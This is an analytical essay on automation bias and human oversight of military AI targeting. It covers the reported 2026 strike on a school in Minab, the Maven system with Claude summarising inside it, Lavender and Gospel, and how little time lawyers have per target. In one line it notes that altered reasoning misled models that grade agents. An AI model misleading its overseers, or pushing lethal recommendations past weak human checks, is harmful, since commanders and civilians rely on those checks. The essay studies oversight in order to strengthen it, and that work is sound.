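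BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which people used AI to assess job candidates. Showing them several ratings for each candidate instead of one overall score reduced their over-reliance on the AI, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not. If soldiers respond the same way, a rule that the commander remains responsible will not by itself make anyone check more carefully.

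People can make fewer mistakes with a tool than without it, even when it leads to automation bias. In a 2023 study that BrainFacts also describes, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in medical scans, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2 in every 100 diagnoses, to automation bias. The AI therefore prevented many more mistakes than it caused. A military tool could also do this, but it would have to work as well on the battlefield as in its trial, and an enemy would be trying to prevent that.

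Romeo and Conti (2025) write in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in modern workplaces that use AI remains limited. Language models may make checking harder than the aircraft experiment suggests, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In tests by Khalifa and colleagues, altered reasoning misled the models that graded agents, and a tired analyst might be misled just as easily.

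### What training can change

Many governments rely on a human decision-maker to keep military AI under control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode that person's ability to control it meaningfully. Hawley writes that officials had long required "positive human control" of Patriot without defining it, and that in his experience they were satisfied with "a warm body at the system's control station".

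Training is the usual remedy, and Directive 3000.09 requires it for autonomous weapons. But the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained. The problem was the content of the training, which an Army board criticised for relying on "rote drills". These prepared crews to carry out a procedure quickly but not to recognise when it was wrong.

After 2003, Army instructors added incidents like the shootdowns to the course and taught operators how to question Patriot's classification of a target. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the course was not much longer than before and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

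After the McCain collision, the NTSB recommended that sailors show they are proficient in every function of the steering system, including transferring control between stations. It also asked the Navy to correct the manuals and restrict backup mode to emergencies. Navy officials told ProPublica that they had improved training throughout the fleet, and the Navy planned to fit destroyers with physical throttles and simpler screens. Changing the equipment has an advantage over training alone because a throttle that sailors can feel still helps them when they are tired or new.

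Hawley's experience suggests that operators of AI tools need to practise on difficult cases, including ones where the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence. This practice uses time that AI is supposed to save. An analyst who no longer studies aerial photographs may gradually lose the ability to see that the tank finder has flagged a barn. That risk complicates the hope, described in Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, that users will hand technical details to the software and spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful.

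An army can test whether its training works by planting known errors among a tool's outputs and counting how many the operators catch. Asking operators how confident they feel would not show this. If a crew catches 27 of 30 planted errors, the best estimate of its catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, uncaught errors would then make up between 0.2% and 2.7% of all outputs. Planting more errors would narrow the range.

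The exercise also has to surprise the crew. Ding recounts that when GAO examined trials of Aegis in the 1980s, it found that crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance. Operators who know that an error is coming will look for it, so they will catch a larger share of errors in the exercise than in ordinary use, when the tool has been right for weeks.

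## Legal advice before an attack

A tested and approved tool can still help a commander attack the wrong building. The last check that might prevent this is often a military lawyer's advice on the particular attack. In a planned air campaign, the lawyer reads a file that analysts have assembled, increasingly with software, and rarely sees the building itself. The lawyer then advises whether attacking the target described in the file would be lawful.

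### One target from nomination to assessment

Suppose American analysts believe an enemy army stores missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. An analyst nominates the warehouse as a target and records the reasons. If others accept the nomination, the warehouse goes on a target list. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

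Intelligence specialists may then vet the target by checking that the evidence behind it is accurate. They might look for lorries that carry missiles, or for signs that the army has moved out. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

The lawyer considers whether the warehouse is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and whether the commander has taken practicable precautions. The commander then decides whether to attack. In the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, reviewers look at the target again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel.

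After the strike, analysts assess the damage and any harm to civilians. They may discover that the warehouse held furniture. That finding can improve the file for the next attack, but it cannot undo any harm to people who were inside.

The main American decision-support system for this work is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of Project Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots carry information such as an object's coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions, and language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. Software can therefore influence the nomination, the file the lawyer reads and the options the commander sees. Because the American definition of a weapon system is narrow, this software may never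 have had a weapons review.

The Department of Defense regards the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, as proof that the approach works. Stanley (2026), in testimony for the House Armed Services Committee, reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption. He said this growth had reduced the time Central Command needs to synchronise targeting. These figures measure use and speed, not how often the targets were correct.

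### What the lawyer takes on trust

A lawyer can judge some parts of the warehouse file but has to rely on other people for the rest.

| In the file | What the lawyer can judge | What the lawyer normally takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The label "missile store" | Whether a missile store is a military objective | Whether the building still is one |
| A satellite image | Whether there are houses nearby | Whether a newer image shows something different |
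| An estimate of five civilian deaths | Whether five deaths would be excessive | How many people are in and around the building |
| The proposed bomb | Whether a smaller one would do | Whether the bomb will perform as it did in tests |

A conscientious lawyer will ask about the right-hand column, but the lawyer needs time to ask and someone has to be able to find the answer. If the only evidence that the army has moved out is in a database that neither the lawyer nor the analyst can search, the lawyer may still get the wrong answer.

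### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school was beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

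President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) describes evidence from news organisations and researchers that an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hit the area. The United States was the only country in the war with Tomahawks. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). But more than four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026).

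Counts of the dead differ. The research group Airwars spent months checking names and ages before publishing the most detailed count, which it summarises in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT gives Iranian state media's figures, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives an early press figure.

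| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 157 identified, with a possible total of up to 168 | 123 of those identified |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| Iranian state media, in KEYT | 182 | 168 |
| Early press figure, in Gizmodo | At least 175 | Most of the dead |

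The UN mission and Airwars both report 157 dead, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. On 11 March The New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to point to the US military.

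The Los Angeles Times later gave a fuller account, which The Decoder summarises. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the images on file were seven years old.

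More recent evidence was easy to find. According to Albergotti, satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. But a reviewer who looked only at the old images would have had little reason to doubt the label.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When journalists asked about these flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not address them directly and referred instead to its analysts' thorough work. Iran's navy had also been a lower priority for the agency than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, according to The New York Times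 (2026), which may help explain why nobody corrected the entry.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that he could barely fill posts as early as 2017.

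Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026) reports a more serious allegation, which appeared in July, that senior commanders had knowingly ignored warnings in key databases that intelligence was out of date. Σγούρδου (2026), a Greek article in *CNN*, attributes the same claim to the American broadcaster. The Department of Defense and Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was continuing.

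This allegation does not necessarily contradict the story of the lost note. The commanders may have seen a general warning that an entry was old without seeing the analyst's observation about this building. If so, the failure was partly one of judgement, and better-connected databases would have removed only some of the risk.

### What is known about AI's part

Officials have confirmed that the military used AI in the campaign, but not that it contributed to this strike. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that troops were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". The New York Times reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but the military has not published an answer.

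Albergotti's sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, blamed humans rather than AI. By their account, the compound was a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images. AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, so the military would not have needed it to find a building that had been on a list for years.

In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, citing people involved in the internal review, according to a summary by EconoTimes. These people said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's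 role. Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

Both accounts could be true. Analysts could have left a false label in the database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and a person could have approved it. It remains unknown whether Maven made a difference. Planners might have picked the same entry without it. But a recommendation from new software may have made a seven-year-old record look like a fresh finding, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people could have checked it less carefully as a result.

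Reports also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

Air Force Times cites department data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and measure only object recognition. A program that recognised every vehicle in Minab correctly could still have recommended the school if it took the building's purpose from the database.

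### The unpublished investigation

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. According to the CNN report, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth, asking him to say by 26 October when they would be published. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered a report that officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to publish them.

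The elections have passed, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report that the department had released the final investigation. The accounts of the analyst's note, the ignored warnings and Maven's recommendation therefore come from news reports based largely on unnamed sources, not from official findings.

### Correct advice about the wrong building

Nobody has published the legal advice on the Minab target, but a competent lawyer could have approved the attack if the file listed the site as an "IRGC naval facility", included an image of a walled compound and mentioned no civilians. A naval base is a military objective by its nature. With no civilians expected inside, the lawyer would have little to weigh against the military advantage. The advice that the attack was lawful would be correct for the base described in the file, but it would not apply to the school that was actually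 there. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

Operational legal advice is designed to catch a commander's plan to bomb a known school or to use a bomb too large for a crowded street. The lawyer will catch a factual error only if the file contains some sign of it or the lawyer insists on new evidence.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a correct legal opinion on the file is not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Amnesty International reaches a similar conclusion.

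In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as naming the crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack", and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, also describes a finding of indiscriminate attacks. EconoTimes quotes a different crime, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, notes that the finding also covered a second American strike. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply.

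Anzalone also reports that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That does not prove that anyone knew the building was a school, because planners may have aimed at it deliberately, believing it was part of the base, as the reported American findings suggest.

In the commanders' defence, the law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time, and the analyst's note was in a tool that did not reach them. This defence is strongest for a target that appears suddenly, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. It is much weaker for a building that had been on a list for years, when the school appeared in business listings and changes to the site were visible in satellite images. An armed force also cannot easily claim that it could not get information that one of its own country's analysts had written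 down. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires taking the strike seriously to reform and prevent another failure.

### Lavender and Gospel

The reported error in Minab was years old. The allegations about Israel's targeting in Gaza concern recommendations that software produced during the fighting, often faster than officers could examine them. One program, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

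Most of the claims come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In April 2024 the two outlets reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers said that a check of several hundred cases had shown that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that the army then authorised them to rely on it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft, citing the magazine, describes approval as "a few seconds of rubber-stamping".

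The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of the law and its own rules. It has acknowledged using Gospel, but says the system makes recommendations to an analyst, who must also identify the target.

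The denial does not fully settle the dispute, because software that compares sources could also produce a ranked list of people. The allegations are detailed, but outsiders cannot verify them without records of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers rejected. Neither the army nor the magazine has published these records.

If the allegations are accurate, the review could have caught few mistakes. Suppose Lavender recommends 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. If 5 of the 100 are women, an officer who checks only the target's sex will catch those 5 mistakes and approve the other 95. At 20 seconds each, the officer would review all 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours.

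### How many minutes a lawyer has

A simple calculation shows how the number of targets limits legal advice. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real headquarters. If L lawyers are on duty for H hours and N targets arrive, the average time for each target is

60 × L × H / N minutes

If ten lawyers are on duty throughout a 24-hour day and there are 1,000 targets to review, a lawyer has an average of 14.4 minutes for each target (60 × 10 × 24 / 1,000). In that time, the lawyer could read a short file and ask one or two questions, but could not wait for a satellite to take a new picture. Keeping ten lawyers on duty in eight-hour shifts would require 30 lawyers.

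Lawyers would also have less time per target than the average during the busiest periods. If 400 of the targets arrived in the first two hours, ten lawyers would have three minutes for each.

Reviewing targets before the war leaves lawyers more time for new ones. If they had already reviewed 900 of the 1,000 targets and needed two minutes to reconfirm each one, that would take 1,800 of the 14,400 available minutes and leave 126 minutes for each of the 100 new targets.

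This is the best reply to the complaint that no lawyer could properly review 1,000 targets in a day, but it holds only if the earlier reviews are still accurate. In two minutes, a lawyer can confirm that a target's file is unchanged but can't check whether the building has changed. More lawyers that day might not have saved the Minab school, since several reviews in calmer years had missed the reported error.

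Speed may also tempt commanders to skip work that they would have time for when planning in peacetime. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Legal advice could improve if commanders spent the saved hours on verification, but if they used them to add more targets, lawyers would have less time for each one.

### Software that drafts legal justifications

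Software could relieve the lawyers by writing the first draft of the legal case for a strike. Some reports suggest that American targeting software already does this, but public evidence does not establish it. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what role AI had, "if any", in "making legal determinations" during the Iran campaign. Their question shows that they were concerned about the practice, but it is not evidence that the practice exists. Albergotti's description of Maven mentions suggested targets, priorities, fuel, munitions and document summaries, but not legal drafting.

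If the practice exists, it would weaken the independence of legal advice. A program might nominate the warehouse because the database lists it as a missile store, then draft a paragraph saying that the warehouse is a military objective for that reason. The lawyer would have two documents that seem to support each other, although both rest on the same database entry. If the army moved out last year, both would be wrong.

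A draft also changes the lawyer's task from writing the reasoning to editing it. While writing the reasoning, a lawyer may notice that nothing in the file shows when anyone last saw a missile. A lawyer editing a fluent draft is more likely to correct its wording and accept its facts, and would be strongly tempted to do so with 14 minutes for each target.

The army could use similar software with less risk by having it test the facts in the file while the lawyer still writes the advice. The software could list every fact the advice depends on, with its source and date, and search for evidence against each one. For the warehouse, it might report that only one source says missiles are stored there and that the latest sighting is four years old.

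### Does a human approval give control?

Critics of military AI raised the problem of speed at a congressional hearing on 16 September and said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was probably the hearing on the human rights implications of military AI that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

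The presence of a person in the targeting process is a poor measure of how much that person decides. A commander who can approve or reject 1,000 recommendations has formal authority over all of them, but real control only over those that someone has time to question. Craig Jones, who wrote a book on military lawyers, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the technology reduces tens of thousands of hours of human work to seconds and minutes. The research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that decision-support systems, like autonomous weapons, affect people's role in targeting decisions.

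The opposing argument is that better software was needed in the Minab case. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that connecting databases and adding AI will reduce errors. An automatic check against a public service such as Google Maps could have shown a reviewer that the "naval facility" appeared to be a school. Albergotti reaches a similar conclusion, because AI can search far more information than the analysts who missed the listing could.

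An invented example shows how useful such a check could be. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list pass into civilian use each year. After seven years without an update, the share that has changed is

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 6.8%

On a list of 1,000 buildings, that is about 68 mistakes. A program compares every entry with public maps and recent images. It flags 90% of the buildings that have changed and wrongly flags 5% of those that have not. Analysts would receive about 108 warnings, 61 of them correct. If each check takes 30 minutes, they could investigate every warning in 54 hours, whereas checking the whole list by hand would take 500 hours.

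The program would still miss seven buildings. It would help even less if commanders took the lack of a warning as proof that a target was military, or if, as alleged in July, they ignored the warnings they received.

The critics and the supporters are mostly describing different steps in the process. Software can improve a target's file by searching for contradictory evidence, but if it adds targets faster than people can read the files, they have less time to examine each one. Maven can do both, so a general argument for or against AI in targeting doesn't address which task to give it.

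There is little evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A companion article, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), explains that the analysis covers early use of the system in Somalia. The rise in deaths after Maven arrived does not prove that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed. But the finding puts the burden of proof on officials who say the technology protects civilians.

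### Keeping target files current

The simplest remedy for an outdated file is to show its age. Next to the label "missile store", the lawyer's screen could display the date an analyst last confirmed the label and the date of the newest image. Both dates have to refer to the evidence, not to the last time someone opened the record, because otherwise several careless reviews would have made the Minab entry look current.

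A date is easy to ignore, especially if most of the entries on the screen are old. A stronger rule would prevent anyone from approving a building as a target until an analyst had compared its file with a recent image and searched public sources. At 30 minutes per building, ten analysts working eight-hour days could check 1,000 buildings in just over six days, which is a modest amount of work for a planned campaign. The rule would work less well for moving targets, because a launcher may be gone before the check is finished, but outdated information is less of a problem there because launcher sightings are usually recent.

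Commanders will want an exception for emergencies, and they could have one if the system recorded who used it, what the file showed at the time and why the attack could not wait. A lawyer should also be able to block an approval until someone answers a question about the evidence. Without that power, a lawyer who doubts the date on an image can only mention the doubt in the advice, where the commander may miss it.

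Re-verification could also miss the analyst's note if it remained in an unconnected tool. The person doing the check needs to search every relevant database, and anyone who finds a contradiction needs a way to suspend the target immediately. If the analyst had been able to mark the Minab entry "possibly a school, do not strike until checked" in 2019, the warning would not have depended on someone finding the note seven years later.

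Members of Congress and outside experts have focused on getting information from the department. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose that lawmakers question officials about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm. In June, Ansari (2026) proposed an amendment that would require a report on the accuracy and reliability of the AI tools used, including false positives, false negatives and any decisions made without human confirmation. Human Rights Watch wants states to immediately disclose AI's role in their use of force.

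None of this can work without records. According to Tech Policy Press, when journalists and others pressed the department about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. To answer that question in future, a headquarters would have to save each recommendation with the software version that produced it, the data it relied on, any changes people made and how long they spent reviewing it.
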